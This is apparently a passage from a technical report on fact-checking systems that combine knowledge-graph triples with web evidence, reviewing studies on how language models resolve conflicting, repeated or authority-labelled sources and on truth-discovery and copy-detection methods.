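In WKGFC, a system by Gong and colleagues, an agent (a language model that picks its own next step) decides whether to search the web. The agent always starts by fetching triples about the names in the claim from the knowledge graph. It can then expand that set by one step in the graph, search the web, or give a verdict. It searches the web only when it considers the graph evidence insufficient. Gong and colleagues restrict web searches this way because pages may contain misinformation.

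This is more flexible than a fixed stopping rule, since the agent can aim its search query at whatever the graph lacks. But the decision to search still rests on the graph alone. K is a direct answer to the question of who runs Norvane, and it has no end date or other sign that anything has changed. The agent would have little reason to look further. (In their error analysis, Gong and colleagues count wrong verdicts based on the initial graph alone as over-confidence.)

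If the agent does search the web, WKGFC filters the pages and converts the useful sentences into triples that fit the graph's format. It skips triples that the graph already contains. If a triple adds detail about an entity in the graph, WKGFC attaches it to that entity as a note. The original facts serve as "higher-precision anchors" in the enlarged graph.

In the Norvane case, W4 yields (Norvane, chief executive, Alan Brook). K already contains this triple, so WKGFC skips it, which is sensible because an undated profile should not make an old triple look better confirmed. W1 yields (Norvane, chief executive, Dana Reyes), which is not in the graph and contradicts a triple that is. Gong and colleagues describe no step for that situation. If WKGFC adds the new triple, the enlarged graph lists two chief executives, and the model that gives the verdict has to detect the contradiction without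 help. K's role as an anchor could also bias it towards Brook. The date in W1 would resolve the contradiction, but only if the conversion to a triple keeps it.

So WKGFC, unlike the pipeline of Kolli and colleagues, can expose a conflict, but only if the agent has searched. Gong and colleagues also use the agent's self-critiques to improve its prompts, and these critiques can record that it mishandled a contradiction. The missing step would fit into the fusion stage. *AutoVerifier* (2026) includes a similar step. It matches each claim triple with triples from independent sources, labels whether they corroborate or contradict it, and records the cause of any contradiction. In WKGFC, such a label would mark K and the Reyes triple as contradictory before the model reads them.

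### What happens when a second source is added

The earlier scores for the graph alone and the web alone come from an ablation in which Gong and colleagues ran WKGFC with parts switched off. Besides FEVER and AVeriTeC, they used HOVER, whose claims take facts from several Wikipedia articles to check, and LIAR-New, a set of recent political claims. The figures are balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Evidence and control | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
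|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Graph and web, no agent | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Graph only, agent with improved prompts | 76.5 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| Graph and web, agent with original prompts | 89.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Graph and web, agent with improved prompts | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Adding the knowledge graph to the web raised the score on FEVER by almost six points, even without an agent. It made practically no difference on HOVER and LIAR-New. On AVeriTeC, the dataset closest to the work of real fact-checkers, it lowered the score from 72.4% to 69.4%. The agent with its original prompts recovered only part of that loss, and the complete system scored less than a point higher than the web alone.

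Conflict between the two sources is one plausible explanation. Claims in AVeriTeC often concern recent events, on which a knowledge graph is likely to be out of date. If stale triples contradicted good web pages and the model followed the triples, accuracy would fall in this way.

But the ablation does not show that this happened. Gong and colleagues do not report how many claims had conflicting evidence, or whether the errors were concentrated among those claims. The combined and web-only versions may also have used different search queries. Without the agent, the combined version did not base its web queries on the graph evidence, but the description of the web-only version does not establish that it used the same queries.

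The three-point fall is small enough to be partly due to chance. The AVeriTeC test had 465 claims, of which 73.7% were refuted, so only about 122 were supported. Each supported claim is therefore worth about 0.4 points of balanced accuracy, and getting seven or eight more of them wrong would account for the whole fall. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran one configuration twice on 293 claims with identical inputs, and the model changed its verdict on 20 of them. They did not treat differences of up to four points as evidence that one method was better. Their samples were smaller and their model was different, but a single three-point gap deserves similar caution. The WKGFC paper also reports two scores for the full system on LIAR-New, 70.8% in the ablation and 81.3% in the main results, and does not explain the difference.

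Irrelevant evidence could produce the same fall without any contradiction. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) tested five language models with evidence from Google, Wikipedia and the medical database PubMed, first separately and then merged. On LIAR, an older set of political claims, merging the three sources lowered every model's accuracy by 9 to 12 points compared with Google alone. The study used no knowledge graph, and PubMed is unlikely to contradict many statements by politicians, so the weaker sources probably lowered accuracy by adding irrelevant material. On AVeriTeC, merging raised accuracy for three of the models, by up to 13 points, and barely changed it for the other two, which suggests that using several sources is not harmful in itself.

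To tell the two explanations apart, one could group the claims by whether the graph contradicts the web, agrees with it or has nothing relevant, then compare accuracy with and without the graph in each group. If conflict were the cause, the loss of accuracy would be concentrated in the claims where the graph contradicts the web.

### Consulting both sources every time

The alternative to a KG-first pipeline is to query both the graph and the web for every claim and decide only after both have returned. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the advantage of waiting in *OmniRetrieval*. For each question, one version of their system picked the most promising of 309 collections, which included Wikidata, text collections and databases, and searched only that one. Another version searched up to three and then chose among the results. Averaged over five language models, retrieval accuracy was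 40.0% for the first and 44.3% for the second. Baek and colleagues explain that the first version could not recover from a bad choice. However, their task was to find relevant evidence. K is already relevant to the Norvane claim, so a fact-checker there faces the harder task of choosing between relevant sources that disagree.

*Cognition on Graph* (2026) describes a question-answering system, not a fact-checker, that reads Wikidata and Wikipedia together at each step of a search. It uses names found in the text as new starting points in the graph, which helps where the graph has gaps. Across six sets of questions, it gave the exact answer 56.3% of the time with both sources, 49.4% without the graph and 48.4% without the text. On one set whose questions come from a graph, it did slightly better without the text.

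That system merges what it finds into a single summary after each step. Removing the summary lowered the average score to 52.7%, so it helps the system find answers. In fact-checking, though, the summary can also leave out a conflict between sources. If the summary of K and W1 reads "Norvane's chief executive is Alan Brook", the model that gives the verdict gets no sign that a source disagreed. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls this failure "conflict missed" and applies the label when an agent's sources contradict one another on the main point and the agent blends them into one conclusion without mentioning the contradiction.

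A system that consults both sources can detect a conflict only if it keeps their evidence separate long enough. One way to do this is to get a verdict from each source before combining them. Biswas and Uzuner do this with their three sources and also record the model's confidence in each verdict, using the logarithm of the probability it gives that verdict. Confidence was highest when all three sources led to the same verdict and lowest when all three differed.

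They propose the spread of these scores as a measure of disagreement, but the spread alone can mislead. Suppose the graph leads to "refuted" with a probability of 0.95 and the web leads to "supported" with the same probability. The spread is zero, although the verdicts are opposite. A system therefore has to compare the verdicts before it compares the confidence scores.

Another approach puts all the evidence into one prompt but asks for a stance on each item. Pavlíček and colleagues do this with text passages, then use a program to check the model's verdict against the stances. If some passages support the claim and others refute it, the program accepts only "conflicting evidence" and changes any other verdict to "not enough information". The final verdict is therefore never "supported" or "refuted" when the model has noticed a conflict. But the rule also treats apparent conflicts as real,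 so given W1 and W4 it would reject the correct verdict on Norvane, "supported". On AVeriTeC, this rule and three others together reduced accuracy by six points, to 65.0%. A program like this should run after the five checks and count only the contradictions that remain.

The wording of the prompt can also help. A prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tells the model that conflicting evidence "must be exposed, not outvoted by repeated or copied passages". This addresses the problem of W2 and W3 repeating W1, though the model may not follow the instruction. Zhao and colleagues built the ConflictQA benchmark to measure how models behave when given graph and text evidence that disagree.

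### What the extra searches cost

At the fallback rate that Kolli and colleagues report, a KG-first pipeline searches the web for about 230 of every 1,000 claims. At three to five queries per claim, that is 690 to 1,150 queries, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for searching on every claim. Baek and colleagues note that cost rises in proportion to the number of sources. Waiting time need not rise as much, because the two lookups can run at the same time and the user waits only for the slower one.

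The saving also depends on the graph stage needing little computation. This holds for the pipeline of Kolli and colleagues, which looks one step into the graph and classifies five triples. WKGFC searches more widely. With the settings Gong and colleagues chose, its graph stage can take up to 16 graph queries and 21 language model calls to reach a verdict, so a web search adds little by comparison.

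Agents also need more model calls. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search and judgement with several methods that let a model decide whether to search again. The single search needed about one model call per claim. A method that asked the model whether its evidence was sufficient needed 2.1 to 2.5 calls, and an agent that chose its own search tools needed 4.3 to 7.2. None was more accurate than the single search when the evidence was easy to find. When the same claims had to be checked against all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages, the single search's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and the more elaborate methods did not recover the loss. The study used one small model with 9 billion parameters, and a stronger model might use its extra searches better. Still, for a builder who can make only one improvement, searching the web for every claim looks like a better choice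 than adding an agent that decides when to search.

Where even that is too expensive, the relation in the claim can guide the choice. A birthplace does not change, so a graph verdict on one is fairly safe to accept. Claims about facts that go out of date, such as who holds a post, should go to the web regardless of what the graph contains. The builder can then search the web for a random tenth of the claims the graph has settled, or about 77 of the 770. The results would show how often the web contradicts a verdict the system would otherwise have issued unchecked.

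## How language models err when graph and text disagree

When a system searches both the graph and the web for every claim, its language model will sometimes receive conflicting evidence from the two and have to choose between them. In their ConflictQA benchmark, Zhao and colleagues gave 12 models questions along with graph triples and text that disagreed. Every model did much worse than when the triples and text agreed.

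### How ConflictQA creates a conflict

The questions come from WebQSP and CWQ, two older question sets whose answers are in a knowledge graph. For each question, Zhao and colleagues collected true evidence of both kinds and then made a false version of each:

1. A program follows the graph outwards from the entity in the question until it reaches a correct answer. Three people check the path, and it stays only if all three accept it. One question asks for the birthplace of the director of *Roma*. A path from the film to the district where the crew shot it, and from there to Mexico City, ends at the right answer but is no evidence of where the director was born.
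2. The true text is the opening summary of the Wikipedia article about the answer. If the summary lacks a fact that the triples contain, GPT-4o adds it with as few changes as possible.
3. GPT-4o invents plausible wrong answers, as many as there are right ones.
4. To make false triples, the researchers put the wrong answers in place of the right ones and leave the relation alone.
5. GPT-4o turns the false triples into text in the style of Wikipedia.

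ConflictQA has 802 single-source questions, which need one fact that either the graph or the text can supply, and 430 two-source questions, which need facts from both. For example, the two-source question "Which city is the movie awarded the 2018 Golden Lion filmed in?" requires the graph because the text does not mention the award.

Zhao and colleagues warned the models in the prompt that the evidence "may contain conflicting or inconsistent information", and had them answer without first writing out their reasoning. They ran every test with the evidence in two orders and averaged the results. They reported F1, which gives partial credit, and exact match, the share of questions for which the model's list of answers was identical to the correct list.

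### When one source is wrong

These are the exact-match scores of seven of the models on single-source questions, in per cent.

| Model | Both sources right | Triples wrong | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.8 | 32.7 | 49.0 |
| Mistral Large | 78.2 | 29.3 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 30.3 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
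| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |

Each of the 12 models lost more than half of its exact matches when given wrong triples. Wrong text did less damage to every model, though the difference was small for Mistral Large. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on triples because triples are short and explicit.

This makes an error on the Norvane claim more likely, because K, the outdated item, is short and explicit. The warning in the prompt did not prevent these errors either, so a builder cannot expect much from a sentence telling the model to watch for conflicts.

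### Answering directly or step by step

Zhao and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. When the triples were wrong, this raised the exact-match scores of all 12 models except o3-mini. When the text was wrong, weaker models such as Qwen3-8B made more errors, while GPT-5.1 and other strong models still improved.

In the written reasoning, models often justified their choice by pointing to the "detailed context" in the text. One case concerns the place of death of the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit." The evidence consisted of a triple and two passages:

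- The triple gives Richard Nixon's place of death as New York City, which is correct.
- A short passage attributes the quotation to Nixon.
- A passage of about 200 words on Los Angeles mentions, among other things, that Nixon died there.

Asked for a direct answer, GPT-4o named both cities. With chain-of-thought prompting it noticed the contradiction, judged the text more reliable because of its detail, and answered only "Los Angeles". (XoT, a two-stage prompt that Zhao and colleagues propose as a remedy, led it to New York City.)

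Most of the detail in the Los Angeles passage is about the city. Only one clause concerns Nixon's death, and it contains no more information than the triple. The model therefore found the conflict by reasoning step by step, but resolved it for a poor reason. A fact-checker would face the same problem with W4, which may describe Norvane at length and get everything right except the chief executive's name.

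DeepSeek-V3.2 can run with or without a reasoning phase, which allows a closer comparison. Reasoning raised its exact-match score on single-source questions from 30.3% to 33.2% when the triples were wrong, but lowered it from 53.4% to 40.2% when the text was wrong. This pattern is consistent with the model relying more on text when it reasons, but that would explain only part of the fall, since reasoning also lowered the score by seven points when both sources were right.

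### Questions that need both sources

On two-source questions, wrong text lowered the three reasoning models' scores more than wrong triples did. Wrong triples cut exact match by 20% to 33% of its original value, and wrong text cut it by 35% to 52%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more heavily on text while they reason.

Five of the nine general models, including GPT-4o, also lost a larger share of their exact matches to wrong text than to wrong triples. GPT-5.1 was among the four that did not. Its exact-match score fell from 58.1% to 33.7% with wrong triples, a relative loss of 42%, and from 82.8% to 55.6% with wrong text, a relative loss of 33%.

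Those different starting scores reveal a problem with the comparison. For two-source questions, Zhao and colleagues added false evidence to the true evidence instead of replacing it, and the amounts differed greatly:

| False evidence added | Triples before and after | Text before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False triples | 1.1, then 3.6 | 535 tokens, unchanged |
| False text | 2.5, unchanged | 50 tokens, then 513 |

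In the test with false text, the true text was only a brief introduction to the entity in the question, so about nine-tenths of what the model read was false. A model could do badly on that test because of the amount of false text, however much it relies on text in general. The single-source questions compare graph and text evidence more fairly, because false evidence of each kind replaced true evidence of about the same length.

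### The order of the evidence

Putting the correct evidence first helped some models and hurt others. When the triples were wrong, Qwen3-8B's F1 score was 19.7 points higher if the correct text came first, while DeepSeek-V3.2's was 7.7 points lower. GPT-5.1's F1 score was 4.8 points lower, but its exact match score barely changed. o3-mini's scores changed the least, by less than one point on every measure.

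Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found a more consistent bias towards earlier evidence when models summarise passages that disagree. They estimated each passage's contribution by using a separate small model to measure how much more likely the summary became when that passage was available. For questions about people or things that share a name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total contribution in summaries by Llama-3.1-8B. An even share would have been about a third, since each question had about three passages. Larger models also drew on the passages unevenly, though less so.

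No single evidence order is therefore safe for every model. A builder can run the verifier twice, once with the graph evidence first and once with the web evidence first, and flag any claim whose verdict changes. This doubles the number of model calls. A stable verdict can still be wrong, because a model that always follows triples will give the same answer in both orders even when the triples are wrong.

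### What a ConflictQA score measures

In the Nixon case, nothing in the evidence shows which city is right. The triple has no reference, and the passages have no author, publisher or date. GPT-4o could have chosen correctly only by drawing on its training data, which very probably included where Nixon died. The same is true of much of the benchmark, because Zhao and colleagues supply no provenance. They also report no scores for models answering without evidence, so readers cannot tell how often a model could have answered correctly from its training alone.

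ConflictQA's questions come from datasets published in 2016 and 2018, so a recent model's memory will usually favour the true answer. In the Norvane case, however, a model trained before March 2026 would have learned the outdated answer, Brook. Making a model rely more on its memory could therefore raise its ConflictQA score, but it would make the model worse at checking claims about recent changes.

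Every model's scores on the two tests add up to less than those of a hypothetical model that reads perfectly but cannot tell which source is right. If that model always followed the triples, it would score 0% when the triples are wrong and 100% when the text is wrong. If it picked a source at random, it would score 50% on both tests. Any fixed mixture of these two policies gives scores that add up to 100%. GPT-5.1's scores of 32.1% and 51.9% add up to 84%, and the highest total of any model, o3-mini's, is 91%.

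One reason the totals fall short of 100% is that models often list both answers, as GPT-4o did with Nixon. Suppose there is one right answer and the model gives it together with one wrong answer. Half of the answers it gave are correct, so precision is 0.5. It found every correct answer, so recall is 1. Then

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

Exact match is 0 because the list contains an extra answer. The result is the same for questions with several right answers when the model lists every answer, since Zhao and colleagues invented equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

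The gap between the two scores therefore gives a rough idea of how often a model listed both. GPT-5.1's F1 score was 46.7% with wrong triples and 68.5% with wrong text. If every partly correct answer was a list of both sides, its answers divide as follows:

| GPT-5.1's answer | Triples wrong | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 32% | 52% |
| Both answers | 22% | 25% |
| Wrong answer only | 46% | 23% |

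By this estimate, GPT-5.1 gave only the triples' answer in 46% of cases when the triples were wrong and 52% when they were right. The estimate is crude, because some wrong answers had nothing to do with the conflict and some partial answers simply omitted an item. But the small difference suggests that the model had little basis for judging whether the triples were true, or made little use of what it remembered.

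In the middle row, the model lists both answers, which a verifier could use to report conflicting evidence. Exact match gives this response the same score as one that confidently names the wrong city.

The step-by-step results also need careful interpretation, because a strong model could raise its exact-match score in both tests by giving a single answer more often, without getting better at identifying which source was right.

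### Artificial conflicts and real ones

Yang and colleagues criticise benchmarks that create conflicts by replacing one name with another. The surrounding content stays the same, so the contradiction is only a shallow one between words. ConflictQA's false triples are made this way. Its false text is more natural, but GPT-4o wrote it to support a given wrong answer, and most errors on the web don't arise that way.

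Real disagreements are more varied. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compares answers from Wikipedia's tables and text with answers from Wikidata. One Wikipedia answer dates the finale of the television series *Designated Survivor* to May 2018, when the show seemed to have ended after two seasons. Wikidata gives June 2019, the end of the third season. Here, unlike in the Norvane case, the graph is more current. For the elevation of Dakar, Wikipedia gives 22 metres and Wikidata 10, possibly because the measurements come from different parts of the city. In other cases, one source is less complete. For a *Pirates of the Caribbean* film, a table lists seven actors, while the graph returns only Johnny Depp.

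The checks for apparent conflicts would settle many such cases, but ConflictQA has no equivalent. One side of each conflict in it is false by design, so a model never gets credit for recognising that both sides can be right.

ConflictQA's task also differs from fact-checking. A question such as "Who runs Norvane?" leaves the answer open, while a claim already contains one. A verifier can return "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence", whereas ConflictQA requires a name. GPT-5.1's 32.1% therefore suggests a weakness to look for in verifiers, but it does not estimate how often they would be right.

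### When text beats triples

Language models do not always favour triples. *Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference. The researchers took pairs of passages that supported contradictory claims and had GPT-4o-mini convert some of them into triples, tables or infoboxes (the fact boxes at the side of Wikipedia articles). Ten models then answered a question based on each pair. To limit the influence of memory, the researchers asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and discarded any fact that it got right even once.

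When triples and text contained matching facts and a model chose one side, it chose the text in 66% of cases. Models chose text over tables in 60% of cases and over infoboxes in 76%.

The two studies share some models, so a difference between models cannot be the whole explanation. In ConflictQA, wrong triples harmed Qwen3-8B more than any other model when the models answered directly. In the test by Liu and colleagues, however, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B chose text over triples in 62% of its one-sided answers.

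The most likely explanation is how easy the relevant fact was to find. ConflictQA's text is about the answer, so a passage on Los Angeles may mention Nixon's death only in passing, while the triple contains only that fact. Liu and colleagues used passages written to support one claim at length, such as a news report about a politician's appointment to the post in question. The warning in ConflictQA's prompt and the filtering out of known facts may also have contributed. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

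Liu and colleagues did test two other features of structured evidence, the number of entries and the formatting. Models chose a set of 12 triples over text more often than they chose a set of four. When the researchers replaced brackets, colons and separators with other characters or blanks, models chose the structured evidence much less often, although the facts had not changed. A graph lookup that returns many triples about Norvane might therefore make K more persuasive without adding any evidence about who runs the company.

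Mixing formats also made models less likely to mention the disagreement. Models reported both claims in 3% to 24% of answers when the evidence was in two different formats, compared with 11% to 44% when both pieces were plain text. This is another reason to write triples out as sentences from a fixed template before giving them to the model.

### Authority and repetition

A source's name can influence a model even when the evidence is otherwise identical. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables differed in a single fact, and each had a fictional source. All 13 models preferred facts with a source to facts without one. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and all 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations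 and social media accounts with more followers.

These preferences are sensible rough guides, but they could lead a model to favor a web page with a named publisher over a bare triple, even if the pipeline discarded a good Wikidata reference for that triple.

When a table from a social media user appeared twice and a conflicting table from a government agency once, the models reversed their preference and favoured the repeated table. Repeating it shifted the answer probabilities by an average of 30 points compared with showing each table once. The shift was 34 points when the researchers attributed the two copies to different users, but only 6 points when they showed the table once and named both users above it. So the models responded far more to the repeated text than to the number of sources.

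Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. Asking a model about its preferences is also an unreliable way to learn them. When Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two sources was more credible, the answer contradicted the model's earlier behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons.

The models also seldom declined to choose, even though the fictional facts were equally plausible and gave them no firm basis for a choice. When Schuster and colleagues left out the sources and added the option "Can't be answered", only one of the 13 models gave that option an average probability above 50%. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise found that models without special training were poor at recognising when retrieved documents could not support an answer.

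Claims of expertise can mislead models in a similar way. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attached wrong hints to medical questions and attributed them to people with different levels of expertise. The greater the stated expertise, the more the hints swayed the three small models they tested. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models were also susceptible to false appeals to authority, more so on factual questions than on questions of preference.

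Showing a model more of a page may not help it judge the source. *AuthorityBench* (2026), which measures a website's authority largely by the links pointing to it, found that models generally judged authority less well when they could also read the page's text. A fact-checking system could assess the publisher separately, before the model reads the page.

### Evidence from newer models

The newest models in ConflictQA's published results date from late 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Later scores labelled "ConflictQA" may refer to a different dataset. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026), for example, reports results on an older dataset of the same name, which tests conflicts between a model's memory and the evidence in its prompt.

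Tests on related tasks suggest that stronger models still have some of these weaknesses. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on conflicts between texts. The best scores were 68.0% on conflicts over time, 61.5% on misinformation and 44.3% on conflicts that require several steps of inference. The Norvane case is a conflict over time, the easiest of the three types. But the researchers had added explicit dates to some of the evidence for conflicts of this type, so dated evidence does not guarantee the right answer.

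More recent models also misjudge how much a piece of evidence should count. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the results of published biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, both models rated the true one higher about three times in four. But by a standard measure of forecasting error, their stated probabilities were no better than answering 50% every time. The models also changed their estimates too much in response to individual results, and gave different estimates when the order of the results changed. A verifier that weights each source by a model's stated confidence would inherit these errors.

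In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to accept a false statement when it is presented as a database record. The model had to give the colour code of a fictional item or abstain. It adopted a false code from a retrieved record in 14 of 24 trials, but in none of 22 when the code appeared only in its own earlier assertion. A repeat showed the same pattern, with 7 of 24 against none.

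Another test undermined the apparent explanation that the model places special trust in records. Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one retrieved by a tool and one pasted into the user's message. The model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the retrieved record contained it and in all 60 when the pasted one did. A claim evidently did not have to arrive through a tool for the model to accept it.

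Labelling the record "unchecked", as part of a longer set of notes about its status, did not help. Claude Opus 5 still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. When the record was right, the model gave the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials with the notes, compared with 11 of 12 without them. These are small tests of one model on one artificial task, and the prompt contained no evidence against the false code. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a model will use provenance well when it is attached to K.

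Access to a second source made a much bigger difference. In a separate run, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a tool to check the code against a reliable record. The model used it in all 144 conversations and answered correctly every time.

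## Weighing the sources and choosing a side

Bronder's last test had a reliable record to settle the matter, but most checks don't, so a verifier needs a method for choosing between sources that disagree. The methods that need the least information use only the type of each source or the number of pieces of evidence on each side. Others estimate how reliable each source is, or how relevant each piece of evidence is to the claim.

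### Fixed priority and majority vote

Under fixed priority, the builder ranks source types in advance, and the system follows the highest-ranking type. FLEEK does this when it lets a single answer from the graph decide alone. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a less strict version for search, which multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability value based on its source type.

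A fixed ranking of sources works well when one source is authoritative on the question, but poorly when reliability varies from fact to fact, as it does in a knowledge graph. For the Norvane claim, ranking the graph first would lead to a verdict of refuted, but ranking the web first would not settle the claim because web pages W1 and W4 disagree.

Majority voting uses only the stance of each item. Three items name Reyes and two name Brook, so the vote gives the correct verdict on Norvane, "supported". But W2 and W3 are copies of W1, and without them Brook would win by two to one. Majority voting assumes that every item is equally reliable and that each author found the fact independently.

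### Truth discovery

Truth discovery is a family of methods from database research that estimate each source's reliability from the data itself. The problem is circular, because a source is reliable if its values are true, but the best sign that a value is true is that reliable sources give it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, start by giving every source the same accuracy, then alternate between estimating which values are true and estimating how accurate each source is.

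They assume that each fact has one true value and n possible false ones, and that a source that gets it wrong is equally likely to give any of the false ones. If A(S) is the accuracy of source S, its vote has the weight

w(S) = log₂( n × A(S) / (1 − A(S)) )

The confidence C(v) in a value v is the sum of w(S) over the sources that give v. The probability that v is true is then

P(v) = 2^C(v) / Σ 2^C(u)

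where the sum runs over every possible value u, including those that no source gives. The new accuracy of a source is the average of P(v) over all the values it gives. The program returns to the first formula with the new accuracies and repeats the cycle until they stop changing.

For example, suppose there are five possible false values. One source with an accuracy of 0.9 gives Reyes, and two sources with accuracies of 0.6 give Brook. Then 2^w is 45 for the first source and 7.5 for each of the others. Adding the weights multiplies these numbers, so Brook gets 7.5 × 7.5 = 56.25, Reyes gets 45, and the four names that no source gives get 1 each. Brook therefore has a probability of 53% and Reyes 43%. But if one of the two weaker sources copied the other, Brook should get only 7.5, and the probability for Reyes rises to 80%.

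Copying does more damage when it affects many facts at once. Dong and colleagues give an example of five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. A plain vote among the first three sources gets four of the five employers right and ties on the last. The other two sources copy from the third, and adding them makes the vote wrong on three of the five. Repeating the cycle makes this worse, because the copied values win the first round, so the sources that share them look accurate and get more weight in the next. The program therefore has to check for copying from the first round.

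The main evidence of copying is shared mistakes. If two independent sources each have an accuracy of 0.8, and there are ten equally likely false values, the chance that both give the same false value is 0.2 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.4%. If one source copies 80% of its values from the other, that chance rises to about 16%, which is 40 times as high. The chance that both give the true value rises only from 64% to 77%, so agreement on a true value is much weaker evidence of copying.

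Once the program has estimated how likely each pair of sources is to involve copying, it discounts the votes:

C(v) = Σ w(S) × I(S)

Here I(S) is the probability that S arrived at its value independently of the sources already counted. A source that certainly copied its value from them adds nothing, and one that may have copied adds part of its weight.

Dong and colleagues tested ways of choosing between conflicting sources on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote among the shops gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. Estimating each shop's accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, as a vote among only the ten shops that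 others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books.

A fact-checker can rarely use truth discovery in this form, because the method needs many facts that the same sources cover. Even in the bookshop data, only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of shops had ten or more books in common. A program can't learn which sources are reliable from five items about one company, unless the system has kept a record of how accurate the same publishers were on earlier claims.

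Looking for shared mistakes also fails to detect sources that copy a good source, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. W2 and W3 are such copies, since the announcement they repeat is correct. The basic method also assumes that facts do not change, so it would count K as an error and lower its estimate of the graph's accuracy, even though the triple was right for about five years.

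### Finding copied reports

A system can also look for copies by comparing texts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-identical match at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and so missed many matches. Of 150 matching pairs they examined, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 were articles shared between titles with one owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

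The same researchers tested whether language models mistake copies for confirmation. They gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical ones. The larger phi4 accepted 21% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently. Rewording a copy can therefore make it more persuasive. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites a similar result from the GroupQA experiment, in which paraphrases of one argument changed a model's answer more readily than the same number of different documents.

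Telling the model about the copying does not reliably solve the problem. Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly changed their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. It had accepted most of the false claims when given a single report without a note, so it apparently treated the note as evidence against the claim rather than as a reason to count the reports as one source. A note that W2 and W3 copy W1 could likewise lead a verifier to reject the true claim about Reyes.

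Retraining is more effective. Schuster and colleagues trained a model to give the same answer with and without repetition, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Only builders who can change the model's weights can use this method.

Removing the copies before the model reads the evidence is simpler. In a test with claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when given every report. When given one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims spread by exact copies and 14% of those spread by rewrites. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also sets the weight of evidence before the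 model answers, by grouping records that depend on the same source.

This works only if the system can recognise the copies. The text comparison found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore added a test that compares names, dates, numbers and quotations. If fewer than 40% of these are new in the later report, the program treats it as a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports.

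It did much worse on ordinary journalism, catching only 17% of articles that reporters had reworked from an agency story or a press release, because reporters usually add names and figures of their own. W2 and W3 are articles like this, and a program could easily miss them. A phrase such as "the company said in a statement" would be a better clue, so a system should save attributions when it collects a page.

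### Giving the model the publisher's record

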